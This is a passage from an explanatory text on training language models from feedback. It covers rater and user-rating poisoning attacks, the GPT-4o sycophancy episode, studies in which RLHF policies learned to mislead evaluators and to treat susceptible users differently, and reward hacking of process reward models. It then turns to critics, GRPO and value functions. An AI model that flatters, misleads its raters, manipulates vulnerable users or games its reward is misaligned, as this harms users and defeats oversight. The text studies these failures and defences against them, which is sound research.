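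Labels can also be wrong without anyone intending it. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, reversed labels in HH-RLHF at random and trained reward models on the result. Reversing 10% of the labels lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. The average gap between the scores of chosen and rejected answers was more sensitive. It halved when about 16% of the labels were reversed for a model with 86 million parameters, and about 33% for one with 2 billion. Which pairs were mislabeled mattered even more. Reversing 30% of the labels nearly destroyed the signal if they belonged to the closest pairs, but left it largely intact if they belonged to the easiest ones. A dishonest rater would also attract the least suspicion by mislabeling close pairs.

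### Users and the thumbs-up button

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This signal is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But users sometimes favour agreeable answers. Someone who hopes to hear that ibuprofen is fine may well give a thumbs-up to an answer that says so.

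OpenAI believes that the changes in the update together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, though it calls this an early assessment. The update also added fresher data and changed how the model used memory, and OpenAI's account does not separate the effect of the ratings from those of the other changes.

Several checks missed the problem. The model did well on OpenAI's standard tests, but none of the tests used to decide on the launch measured sycophancy. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which gives the new model to a small number of users and compares their reactions with those of users on the old one, and people seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, though they were more worried about tone and style than sycophancy. OpenAI trusted the A/B test, completed the release on 25 April and began withdrawing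 it three days later. It has since said that launching the model was the wrong decision.

The A/B test was a poor check on this change because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the new reward had trained the model to get favourable ratings. A model that had learned to please people without helping them would do well on both the reward and the test. OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let behaviour problems block a launch even when the A/B results look good.

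Nobody in this episode was trying to steer the model, but *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) simulated users who were, with only a chat box and the rating buttons. Such a user cannot write the model's answers, but can ask questions that sometimes get a false answer and then rate it up. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model directly on 2,000 rated answers, 200 of them from the attacker. When asked to choose between a true and a false statement about an invented animal, the model picked the false one up to 65% of the time, compared with 5% before.

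The effect mostly disappeared in open conversation. When the researchers asked what the animal was without offering choices, the model gave its original answer, even after training on 5,000 examples, 40% of them poisoned. The exception was insecure code, where the model wrote an unsafe pattern in 60% of its open-ended solutions. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to make a model prefer something it already knows how to do than to teach it a new falsehood. Under DPO, the false statement appeared in only about 11% of multiple-choice answers and 5% of open ones. They call this comparable to the main result, but both rates are far below the 65% reported there.

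Most worryingly, Yang and colleagues found that poisoning still worked when ordinary ratings far outnumbered poisoned ones. After they added 100 poisoned ratings about financial news to 10,000 ordinary ones, the model chose the false headline 73% of the time, compared with 34% without poisoning. The number of poisoned examples seemed to matter more than their share. Earlier theoretical work, which they cite, found instead that an attacker who adds comparisons needs more of them as the honest dataset grows.

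The two results are compatible if honest feedback resists an attack only when both concern the same question. Ten thousand ratings of poems and recipes have almost no effect on what a model learns about the stock market. Hillel and colleagues offer much the same explanation. If it is right, a large volume of honest feedback protects common topics far better than obscure ones.

### Policies that mislead their raters

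Honest raters make mistakes too, and training a model on their approval may lead them to make more. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this on two tasks with known answers. In the reading task, a policy chose between two answers to a question about a long text and argued for its choice. The researchers tried two reward models for this task, one trained on public votes comparing chatbots and the other on people's judgements of similar arguments. In the programming task, the policy earned its reward when its program passed the two simplest tests for the problem, because people in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests to evaluate programs.

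Thirty-five people evaluated the reading answers, with three minutes for each, and ten students evaluated the programs, with ten minutes for each. The evaluators did not know whether an answer came from the policy before or after training.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, public votes | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
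| Reading, judgements of arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three. The trained policy invented more plausible evidence for its wrong answers, and it wrote faulty programs that were harder to read but still passed the evaluators' own tests. The evaluators put in at least as much effort as before.

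Many researchers took this as evidence that ordinary training on human feedback produces misleading policies. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) reports serious problems in the experiment's code. The software cut the reading texts so short that in 86–88% of cases the policy lacked the information it needed to answer, and the reward model never saw the text. A policy trained this way cannot learn to answer correctly, though it can learn to sound right. In the programming task, the software cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions.

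Chandna and colleagues then reran the reading task with the reward model based on public votes, using a newer base model and giving both models the full text. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed near 50%. With the newer base model and the shortened texts, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. They did not repeat the human evaluation or rerun the other two set-ups. They report that Wen's team considers the missing information part of the design, since real evaluators often cannot read everything either, though the original paper does not mention it.

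The figures in the table are therefore weak evidence about well-run training, but better evidence about what happens when neither the policy nor the reward model has the relevant facts. This can realistically happen, for example when a reward model scores medical answers without the patient's kidney results. The easiest protection is to give the policy, the reward model and the raters the information they need to tell a right answer from a wrong one.

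Chandna and colleagues accept that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead, and say that this has already caused trouble in products trained on user feedback. Users also differ in what they will reward. In simulations from *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024), models trained on user feedback learned to treat susceptible users differently from everyone else. Tests that average over all users or use only sceptical testers could easily miss this.

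### Choosing raters, limits and checks

Hired raters cost more than users, but a developer knows who they are and can train them. Users supply far more feedback, though only on what they care to report. *Constraining Participation* (2024), a survey of ChatGPT users, found that people mostly used the feedback buttons to comment on performance and less often to raise harm and bias, even though OpenAI had asked for feedback on risks. A developer could still make use of users' complaints by having hired raters judge conversations that got a thumbs-down, though this would cost some money and reduce users' privacy somewhat.

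That would also separate the person who asks from the person who rates. Rando and Tramèr suggest the same for hired raters, with one person writing the prompt and another ranking the answers, but they did not test it. This separation should stop an attacker working alone, who needs to do both, but not two attackers who cooperate.

Replacing people with AI judges brings other weaknesses. Wu asked 13 language models to choose between answers and then pushed back on their choices. The typical model gave up its choice about 91% of the time.

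A simple precaution is to limit how much any one rater can contribute. If the 40 or so contractors who ranked outputs for Ouyang and colleagues had shared the work equally, each would have supplied 2.5% of the comparisons. Two of them together could have reached the 5% that corrupted Rando and Tramèr's policies, and one could have corrupted the reward model with a fifth of their comparisons. A lower limit means hiring and training more people. It also means detecting fake accounts in user feedback, where the dilution result suggests limiting ratings per topic as well as each rater's overall share. But a limit also restricts the one kidney specialist among the raters, whose judgements on the ibuprofen question are the most valuable.

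Auditing feedback for corruption is difficult. Statistical tests could detect Wu's 10% corruption, but they required several trained models or a reference model known to be clean. Comparing raters with one another takes less work, but dishonest raters are hard to distinguish from those who honestly disagree. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 39% of the labels in HH-RLHF are noisy. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found that dropping inconsistent raters reversed the majority view on whether something was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. Some of those reversals may be corrections, but others may come from excluding people who found the question difficult.

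Developers also cannot rely on raters to notice when someone has changed their answers. Wu showed 50 people the answer they had rejected, told them it was the one they had chosen, and asked them to explain why. They failed to object in 91% of 200 trials. Keeping a secure record of the original click is therefore safer than asking raters to confirm their choice later.

*SAFER* (2025) describes another approach, which uses a reward model's internal features to find the comparisons that influence it most, so that people can check them. The same method can pick out the comparisons that would do the most damage if someone altered them, so a developer has reason to restrict access to the reward model. Reading samples by hand is slow but still worthwhile. Wu recounts how a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset, affected which answer counted as better in nearly half of the examples.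 People found it only by manual inspection, months after the release.

Waiting before asking for a judgement may help with answers that please at first and disappoint later. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first post on the episode, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. The person with the sore back can probably judge the ibuprofen answer better after a month. But fewer people will reply by then, the developer may have replaced the model, and a satisfied user may still have unnoticed kidney damage.

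Judging by outcomes avoids that last problem. When Wen and colleagues trained on actual correctness instead of a stand-in for human approval, correctness improved and the policy's wrong answers misled people far less often. This requires known answers, which are easy to get for programs with good tests but hard to get for medicine. For the ibuprofen question, the nearest equivalent is a review by a pharmacist who has the patient's records and no time limit. A developer can pay for such reviews of perhaps a few hundred answers. It would make sense to keep those out of training and use them as the trusted reference for checking everyone else's feedback.

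## Training a value function to score unfinished work

A pharmacist who marks a finished answer about ibuprofen right or wrong gives a single mark to the whole answer. Suppose the first sentence correctly warns about blood pressure, the second wrongly claims that a month of daily ibuprofen is harmless, and the third wishes the reader well. The pharmacist gives the answer a reward of 0. Training on that reward alone makes all three sentences less probable, including the correct warning.

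This would average out over thousands of answers, because the warning would appear in more good answers than bad ones. But that is a lot of samples, and long tasks probably need more. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) proves an upper bound on the noise in this kind of training, and the bound grows in proportion to the number of steps. A value function, or critic, reduces the noise by giving each step its own score.

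### Predicting the reward from a partial answer

In symbols, the value of a partial answer $s$ is its average final reward $R$:

$$V(s) = \mathbb{E}[R \mid s].$$

The critic that predicts this value is usually a copy of the language model with a scoring head. It resembles a reward model but outputs a number after every token. The simplest way to train it is to use the final reward as the target at every position and minimise the squared error, $(V(s) - R)^2$. Each target here is 0 or 1, but across many similar partial answers, the prediction with the smallest average squared error is their average reward, which is the value.

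Temporal-difference learning also uses the critic's own later predictions as targets. It relies on the temporal-difference error,

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t),$$

where $s_t$ is the text before step $t$, $r_t$ is the reward for that step (zero until the end) and $\gamma$ is a discount that makes later rewards count for less. Language-model training normally sets $\gamma$ to 1, which means no discounting. Training moves $V(s_t)$ towards $r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1})$, so the critic can learn from a step before anyone has scored the finished answer. Researchers call this bootstrapping. Its drawback is that an error in the later prediction spreads to the earlier one.

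The temporal-difference error also estimates how much a step helped. Suppose a three-sentence answer earns a final reward of 0, and the critic predicts 0.5 before the first sentence, 0.7 after it and 0.2 after the second. The error is then +0.2 for the first sentence and −0.5 for the second, which makes a false claim. The third sentence, a friendly ending, gets −0.2 because it ended the answer without correcting the claim.

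A more cautious method subtracts each prediction from the actual final reward, which gives −0.5, −0.7 and −0.2. This penalizes the correct warning, but the error averages out over many answers. If the prediction of 0.7 is accurate, seven in ten answers that begin with the warning earn 1 and three earn 0. The warning's advantage is +0.5 in the first seven and −0.5 in the other three, for an average of +0.2. The one-step method gets +0.2 from a single answer, but only if the critic's predictions are right.

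Generalised advantage estimation blends the two methods:

$$\hat A_t = \sum_{l \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^l\, \delta_{t+l}.$$

The setting $\lambda$ runs from 0, which keeps only the one-step error, to 1, where the intermediate predictions cancel and leave $R - V(s_t)$.

| Sentence | Prediction before it | $\lambda = 0$ | $\lambda = 0.5$ | $\lambda = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct warning | 0.5 | +0.2 | −0.1 | −0.5 |
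| False claim | 0.7 | −0.5 | −0.6 | −0.7 |
| Friendly ending | 0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 |

Long answers need a $\lambda$ very close to 1. With $\lambda = 0.99$ and a 1,000-token answer, the final reward has a weight of only about 0.00004 in the first token's advantage, so that advantage depends almost entirely on the critic. *Le Critique* (Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison, 2026) reports clearly better results on reasoning puzzles with $\lambda = 0.999888$ than with $\lambda = 1$. For an 8,192-token answer, 0.999888 keeps about 40% of the final reward's weight at the first token. Several recent methods set $\lambda = 1 - 1/(\alpha L)$ for an answer of length $L$, which keeps this weight near $e^{-1/\alpha}$ at any length.

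### Comparing whole attempts

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a method that drops the critic, called Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. The policy makes several attempts at the same question, and each attempt's advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}.$$

If four attempts earn rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The successful attempt gets an advantage of +1.73 and each failed one gets −0.58. Every token in a failed attempt gets the same −0.58, whether it belongs to a correct warning or a false claim. As *OR Else* (2026) points out, the result depends on how the standard deviation is computed. Dividing by three instead of four gives each failed attempt −0.50. If all four attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the question.

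GRPO became popular partly because it saves memory by doing without a critic. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), a critic is typically as large as the policy, and *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) estimates that using one doubles the memory needed. The same survey notes that developers can restart a language model from any question as often as they like. They cannot easily do this with a robot, so a robot has more need of a critic.

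Critics also had a reputation for being unreliable. Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, checked one by having the policy finish each partial maths solution many times. The true success rate often rose or fell sharply from one step to the next, but the critic's predictions stayed fairly flat and sometimes moved the wrong way, so they gave little information about which step mattered.

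They trace this partly to using one final reward as the target at every position. For an answer with predictions $v_t$ that average $\bar v$, the squared error splits into

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_t (v_t - R)^2 = (\bar v - R)^2 + \frac{1}{T}\sum_t (v_t - \bar v)^2,$$

and the second term penalises any variation within the answer. In the ibuprofen example, the predictions 0.5, 0.7 and 0.2 have an error of 0.26, while predicting 0.47 throughout would have an error of 0.22. The true values still minimise the average error over unlimited data, so the penalty can only cause flat predictions when the critic has too little data or capacity to learn those values. Li and colleagues also found that neighbouring positions, which share nearly all their text, push the critic in nearly the same direction. Training it on just three widely spaced positions per answer cut its prediction error by 36%, 11% and 21%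 at 30%, 60% and 90% of the way through an answer, and produced better policies.

Making the critic larger may not help. In *Bringing Value Models Back*, Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026) trained one-pass critics with between 0.6 billion and 14 billion parameters to predict the success of one fixed policy. Critics of all sizes had similar errors, and results varied sharply between repeated runs. The researchers attribute this to the single pass and propose a critic that reasons in writing before making its prediction.

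But some of the evidence against critics came from experiments with poor settings. Venkatraman and colleagues note that DeepSeek-R1, which did most to popularise training without a critic, reports only two values of $\lambda$ for long answers, 0.95 and 1. At 0.95, the final reward loses 99% of its weight about 90 tokens back from the end of the answer.

*Best Practice Critic Optimization* (Qi, Zhou and Lee, 2026) describes other faults that are easy to fix. Many critics can predict values outside the possible range of rewards, such as 1.4 when the maximum is 1. When Qi and colleagues limited predictions to the valid range, unstable training became stable. They also found that a critic trained on its own later predictions can appear to fit its targets almost perfectly while the policy's training remains unstable, because those targets contain the critic's errors. Using the actual final reward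 as the target made training steadier. With these and other changes, their method made one attempt per question and matched or beat a group-based method that used the same total number of attempts.

Asadulaev, Ognev and colleagues (2026), in *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs*, offer a theoretical explanation for why GRPO does as well as it does. They argue that it gets some step-by-step information without a critic, because the training signal from later tokens flows back through the network to its processing of earlier ones. Their result is exact for an idealised model with continuous choices but only approximate for real language models.

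### When a critic is worth its cost

Developers now train language models as agents, which may take hundreds of actions to fix a software bug. Repeated attempts take a lot of compute and vary widely in length. GRPO can't use the attempts that finish early until the slowest in their group is done, and the policy may have changed by then. Some real tasks also allow only one attempt.

In *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Hou, Li and colleagues (2026) therefore went back to using a critic and one attempt per task. Their trained model solved 29.8% of problems on SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, compared with 27.0% using an improved version of GRPO and 23.0% before training. The 2.8-point gap between the methods is about 14 of the test's 500 problems, which is modest evidence, but the model trained with a critic also scored about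 4 points higher on each of four maths tests. Developers then used the method to train GLM-5.2, an open model with 750 billion parameters.

Hou and colleagues had to take several steps to keep the critic accurate. They trained it extensively beforehand, updated it twice for every policy update and froze its attention layers, which had been a source of instability. When computing advantages, they also skipped text from the environment, such as error messages, because the policy had not written it. Results were worse when they updated the critic only once per policy update or unfroze its attention layers.

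Wei and colleagues compared GRPO with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the standard method with a critic, in more than 1,200 training runs. The result depended mainly on batch size, meaning the number of attempts behind each policy update. They describe each method by two numbers. The alignment $c$ measures how closely its average update points in the ideal direction, and the noise scale $\nu$ measures how much individual updates scatter. For a batch of $B$ attempts, the expected match with the ideal direction (1 is perfect) is approximately

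$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{1 + \nu/B}}.$$

Suppose a method with a critic has $c = 0.9$ and $\nu = 100$, while GRPO has $c = 1$ and $\nu = 1{,}000$. With 100 attempts, the critic's method scores 0.64 and GRPO scores 0.30. With 10,000 attempts, the critic's method scores 0.90 and GRPO scores 0.95. A larger batch averages out the noise but can't correct a critic that pushes the policy in the wrong direction.

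The training runs mostly followed this pattern. For agents working in a computer terminal, PPO with 128 attempts per update matched GRPO with 512, using an estimated 91 GPU-hours instead of 342. With 2,048 attempts the methods tied, and GRPO used 18–29% less compute. On short maths problems, GRPO caught up with PPO at smaller batch sizes than it did on the terminal tasks. The terminal comparison used one training run per setting and the critics received hidden information about the tasks, so the exact crossover point may not carry over to other projects. It still seems sensible to choose a critic when attempts are scarce or take a lot of compute, and GRPO when they take little.

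### Giving the critic information the policy lacks

Developers discard the critic after training, so it can use information the policy will never have. Venkatraman and colleagues call such a critic a privileged value function. When scoring a half-filled Sudoku grid, a privileged critic receives the completed grid and only has to compare the two. An ordinary critic has to determine whether the half-filled grid can still lead to a solution, which means solving much of the puzzle.

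Any extra information given to the critic must be statistically independent, given the text so far, of the token that the policy is about to choose. A reference answer meets this condition, as do other attempts at the same question and their rewards, but anything that the current attempt produces or earns later fails it. If the critic received the attempt's own final reward, for example, it could predict that reward perfectly, so every advantage would be zero and the policy would learn nothing.

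Venkatraman and colleagues tested the idea on policies with 4 billion parameters, using the full return ($\lambda = 1$). They compared a privileged critic with an ordinary one. When the policy made several attempts per question, they also compared the privileged critic with the group mean that GRPO uses.

- On a mixture of reasoning puzzles, with the correct answer as the extra information, the privileged critic did best both with one attempt per question and with eight. The margin was smaller with eight.
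- For predicting the inputs and outputs of computer programs, the critic received the policy's three other attempts and their rewards. The ordinary critic did slightly worse than the group mean, and the privileged one did better than both.
- The gain over the ordinary critic was largest on Sudoku, where the policy filled in one cell per turn. The ordinary critic fell well behind the group mean, while the privileged critic beat it.

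The privileged critic also explained more of the variation in rewards in every case, as one would expect if better predictions caused the gains.

An ordinary critic can do worse than the group mean when its predictions are poor, especially early in training, so they also tested a blend of the two called TETHER. Its baseline is $(1-\rho)\,b + \rho V$, where $b$ is the average reward of the other attempts and $V$ is the ordinary critic's prediction. Training starts with $\rho = 0$, and after each batch a simple fit moves $\rho$ towards the setting that would have predicted the rewards best. TETHER beat the ordinary critic on all four tasks. It also beat the group mean on the reasoning puzzles and formal mathematical proofs, tied with it on the program task and did worse on Sudoku.

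The comparison with the group mean is not entirely fair, because each run with a critic used two extra machines with eight GPUs each. In the puzzle experiment with eight attempts, that doubled the hardware. Both kinds of critic used the same hardware and settings, so they can be compared fairly with each other.

A second problem is that these results are rewards earned during training. When Qi and colleagues gave a critic the reference answers to 1,460 maths problems, the policy's training reward rose faster. Its score on a separate maths competition also rose faster at first, but began to decline earlier than when the critic had no answers. With so little data, a better critic may help the policy overfit sooner.

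For the ibuprofen question, the critic could be given the grading rubric as extra information, which Qi and colleagues also tried with good results on another task. It could also be given the patient's kidney results, but these would only make its predictions less noisy, and the policy would still have to answer without them.

### Process reward models

A process reward model is meant to judge whether each step is correct, whereas a critic predicts whether the attempt will eventually succeed. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) found that a common way of labelling steps blurs this distinction.

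Training needs a label for each step, usually only up to the first mistake because, as *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) observes, it is hard to say what "correct" means after that. There are three common ways to get the labels. People can read the solutions and mark the steps, a language model can do the same, or a model can complete the solution several times from each step and have its final answers checked. Zhang and colleagues used eight completions per step. A "hard" label counted the step as correct if any of the eight reached the right answer, and a "soft" label recorded the fraction that did.

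Completions are easy to generate, but they don't reliably show whether a step is correct. If the model fixes a wrong step in one completion out of eight, that step gets a hard label of "correct". *SCAN* (2025) explains that a process reward model trained on such labels learns how likely the completing model is to succeed, which makes it a value function for that model.

To compare the three sources, Zhang and colleagues trained process reward models on each and ran two tests. One measured how well the models found the first mistake in a solution, using an F1 score that combines accuracy on flawed solutions with accuracy on sound ones. The other used the models to pick the best of eight solutions.

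| Source of step labels | Labelled solutions | Finding the first mistake (F1) | Accuracy when picking from eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completions, public dataset | 440,000 | 28.9 | 64.3% |
| Completions, their own dataset | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Language-model judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| People | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

Human labels were by far the best for finding mistakes, even with the least data, but they gave no advantage in picking solutions. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to solutions that reach the right answer through faulty steps, which the picking test rewards a model for accepting. None of the four beat a majority vote among the eight answers, which scored 66.2%.

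*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) found that completion-based labels matched human labels poorly however many completions the researchers sampled. Correcting the labels during training raised F1 by up to 27 points. Zhang and colleagues used a simpler method, keeping a solution only if the completions and a language-model judge agreed on where the first mistake was. This discarded about 60% of the data, but training on the rest worked about as well as training on all of it with the judge's labels.

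### Can a policy exploit its critic?

Shan and colleagues claim that critics resist reward hacking and that process reward models are highly susceptible to it. The argument for critics concerns baselines. A baseline is any number subtracted from the reward before training, and if it depends only on the text so far, it has no effect on the average update. In symbols, for a baseline $b(s)$ and a policy $\pi$ choosing an action $a$,

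$$\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, b(s)\, \nabla \ln \pi(a \mid s) = b(s)\, \nabla \sum_a \pi(a \mid s) = b(s)\, \nabla 1 = 0.$$

The probabilities always add up to 1, so their total cannot change and the baseline's contribution cancels out.

For example, suppose the policy mentions the kidneys with probability 0.6, and earns a reward of 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. In the usual parameterisation, the push towards mentioning them is 0.4 times the advantage after a mention and −0.6 times the advantage after an omission. An unhelpful baseline of 0.9 makes the advantages 0.1 and −0.9, so the average push is $0.6 \times 0.4 \times 0.1 + 0.4 \times (-0.6) \times (-0.9) = 0.24$. A baseline of 0.5, or any other number, gives the same average. The policy therefore gains nothing on average by steering towards text that the critic overrates.

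This protects the policy only from the critic's errors. If the reward model scores long answers too highly, the average update still pushes the policy towards long answers. A good critic might even make the problem worse, because it reduces the noise in the updates and the policy could then learn to exploit the reward model's errors sooner.

The guarantee also covers only averages. In the Sudoku experiment, the ordinary critic served only as a baseline, yet the policy learned less with it than with the group mean. Qi and colleagues saw standard PPO collapse even at $\lambda = 1$. They fixed it by changing the rule that limits how far one update can move the policy, a part of training the proof does not cover.

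When $\lambda$ is below 1, the critic's predictions replace part of the actual reward. The policy's choice of words affects those later predictions, so errors in them no longer cancel. Suppose a critic overrates every partial answer that contains "clinical studies confirm" by 0.5. If 300 tokens remain and $\lambda$ is 0.99, the later predictions together carry 95% of the weight, and the phrase gets an undeserved advantage of about 0.48, compared with none at $\lambda = 1$. Qi and colleagues found that training was stable at $\lambda = 1$ but unstable at 0.99 until they limited the critic's predictions to the range of possible rewards. StepFun used the critic's estimate in place of a reward for interrupted answers. This carries a similar risk, because a policy could learn to hit the length limit when the estimate is too high, although StepFun reported stable training.

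A critic keeps learning from actual rewards, so if the policy starts using the phrase everywhere and its answers still fail, the critic's predictions for such answers should fall. Developers usually leave a process reward model fixed, so it lacks this safeguard. Its scores are also part of the reward, so the baseline argument does not apply to them. Under a KL penalty with $\beta = 0.1$, overrating a step by 0.5 multiplies its probability relative to the alternatives by $e^5$, or about 148, in the best policy. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) warns about this exponential effect.

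*Stop Summation* (2025) describes a policy that exploited a process reward model. The reward was the sum of the step scores, and the model gave high scores to steps in which the policy seemed to be thinking, so the policy learned to write only such steps and never solved the problem. Using the lowest step score instead of the sum removed the benefit of adding more steps. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) notes that researchers have studied such failures much less in process reward models than in models that score finished answers.

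The baseline argument also doesn't apply when a value function steers a search. In *KARL* (2026), for example, an agent proposes two candidate steps at each turn and continues with the one that a small value model scores higher. A large error is unlikely to decide the choice between two candidates, but among hundreds, the top-scoring step may well be one that the value model badly overrates. In a test by Shan and colleagues, a one-pass critic picked the best of two candidates 60% of the time but the best of eight only 20% of the time, where guessing would give 12.5%. *Robust Search with Uncertainty-Aware Value Models for Language Model Reasoning* (2025) found that a search steered by an ordinary value model got worse as the number of candidates grew. A version that took the value model's uncertainty into account did 5.5% better with 256 candidates.

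## Whether a quick score can be informative without deliberation

In the test by Shan and colleagues, the one-pass critic picked the better of two candidate steps 60% of the time without writing any reasoning. A signal is informative if it reduces uncertainty about which option is better, and deliberative if it works out reasons on the way to a verdict. Either property can occur without the other. A thermometer gives information without deliberating, while a student who fills a page with confused algebra and then guesses has deliberated but given no information about the answer.

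### How much a verdict tells

Information theory measures uncertainty in bits. If two ibuprofen answers are equally likely to be the better one, finding out which is better resolves one bit. Suppose a judge is right with probability $p$ and errs equally often in both directions. Its verdict then supplies

$$I = 1 + p\log_2 p + (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. A judge that is right 75% of the time supplies 0.19 bits, and one that is right 90% of the time supplies 0.53. At 60%, the critic supplied only about 0.03. The formula contains nothing about how the judge reached its verdict, so an instant score and a ten-page argument with the same accuracy are equally informative.

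A score can carry more information than a bare verdict, because the gap between two scores can indicate confidence. For example, a judge that is always right on one half of the pairs and at chance on the other half is 75% accurate, and its verdicts alone supply an average of 0.19 bits per pair. If wide gaps mark the pairs it is always right on, its scores supply an average of 0.5 bits.

These figures are averages over a particular set of questions. A reward model might supply 0.53 bits per pair on ordinary answers but none on answers that a policy found by exploiting the reward model's errors.

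Deliberation can't supply missing facts. If the text doesn't mention kidney disease, a judge won't discover it by thinking longer. Deliberation can help with a maths problem, because the text already determines whether a solution is correct and the reader only has to work it out. A quick score can also reflect thinking that somebody did earlier. For example, Skywork-Reward-V2 needs only one pass to predict the judgements of people who had been able to look things up.

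### Emotion as a value function

AI researchers who expect a lot from quick signals sometimes point to human emotion. In *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* (2025), an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever described a man who lost all emotion after brain damage. The man stayed articulate and did well on tests, but took hours to choose his socks and made very bad financial decisions. When Patel asked for the machine-learning equivalent of emotion, Sutskever suggested "some kind of a value function thing", though he thought no analogy was very good. He guessed that emotions built in by evolution adjust people's sense of how well things are going.

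Sutskever also argued that emotions work in so many settings because they are simple. Most of them evolved in our mammal ancestors, and they still serve people in a very different world. He gave hunger as a possible exception, since it guides people badly where food is abundant. A one-pass reward model could fail similarly once a policy produces answers unlike those the reward model learned from. Sutskever said value functions would make AI training more efficient, but that developers could achieve the same results without them, more slowly.

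He didn't name the patient, but the description resembles EVR, an accountant who had a brain tumour removed at the age of 35. The tumour and surgery damaged his ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the lower middle part of the front of the brain. *Case studies of focal prefrontal lesions in Man* (Loring and Meador, 2006) recounts that he lost all his savings in a partnership with a man his employer had fired. He then lost several jobs through lateness and disorganisation, and his wife of many years left him. Yet *Human lesion studies of ventromedial prefrontal cortex* (Schneider and Koenigs, 2017) reports that he did as well as or better than other people on nearly all standard tests of intelligence, language and attention.

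The wider evidence only partly fits this account, because patients with this damage have not simply stopped feeling. Schneider and Koenigs describe studies in which patients had weaker bodily reactions to emotional pictures and reported less negative emotion. But in another study, patients responded normally when researchers induced different moods, and they reported more negative emotion in general. Irritability is also a common symptom.

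The hours spent choosing socks don't seem typical either. *Ventromedial frontal lobe damage disrupts the accuracy but not the speed* (Henri-Bhargava, 2012) found that patients made simple choices between things they liked less accurately but no more slowly. Patients did take longer to search for an apartment, a more open-ended task, and still found fewer workable options. In other experiments that Schneider and Koenigs review, patients had inconsistent preferences (such as choosing X over Y and Y over Z but not reliably X over Z), which looks more like the result of a noisy value signal than a missing one.

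### The Iowa gambling task

A card game is the best-known test of whether feelings can guide a choice before reasons do. A player turns over 100 cards from four decks, without knowing when the game will end. Each card pays $100 in two of the decks and $50 in the other two. Some cards also carry penalties, so that on average the player loses $25 per card from the $100 decks and gains $25 per card from the $50 decks.

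Antoine Bechara and colleagues reported in *Deciding advantageously before knowing the advantageous strategy* (1997) that healthy players in a card game began to favour the good decks before they realised which strategy worked. Their skin conductance, a sign of arousal, also began to rise just before risky choices. Patients with prefrontal damage never developed this anticipatory response and kept choosing badly, even after some of them had worked out which decks were bad. The researchers took this as support for the somatic marker hypothesis, which holds that people learn to associate options with bodily emotional reactions, and that these reactions help them decide even when they don't notice them.

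Maia and McClelland (2004), in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, suspected that the players knew more than they had said. The original experiment had used broad prompts, such as asking players to tell all they knew about the game. Maia and McClelland reproduced the original result with 20 students using those prompts. They gave another 20 a detailed questionnaire that asked them to rate each deck and estimate its wins and losses. Nearly every student who was choosing well at a given point could also name a good deck and give figures that justified the choice. The students' answers were more reliably correct than their choices.

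They offered another explanation for the patients' behaviour. The bad decks look good at first, and one of them pays $100 nine times in a row before it takes away $1,250. The patients may therefore have trouble giving up decks that used to pay. When other researchers later shuffled the cards to remove this early advantage, patients with ventromedial damage played about as well as healthy people.

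In *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis* (2005), Bechara, Damasio and colleagues replied that their hypothesis says emotional signals assist decisions with or without conscious knowledge, so it never required players to be ignorant. They argued that dropping a habit also requires an emotional signal to stop. They added that emotion can mislead, since on certain tasks patients without normal emotional reactions decide better than healthy people. This defence makes the hypothesis harder to refute but gives up the most striking part of the 1997 result.

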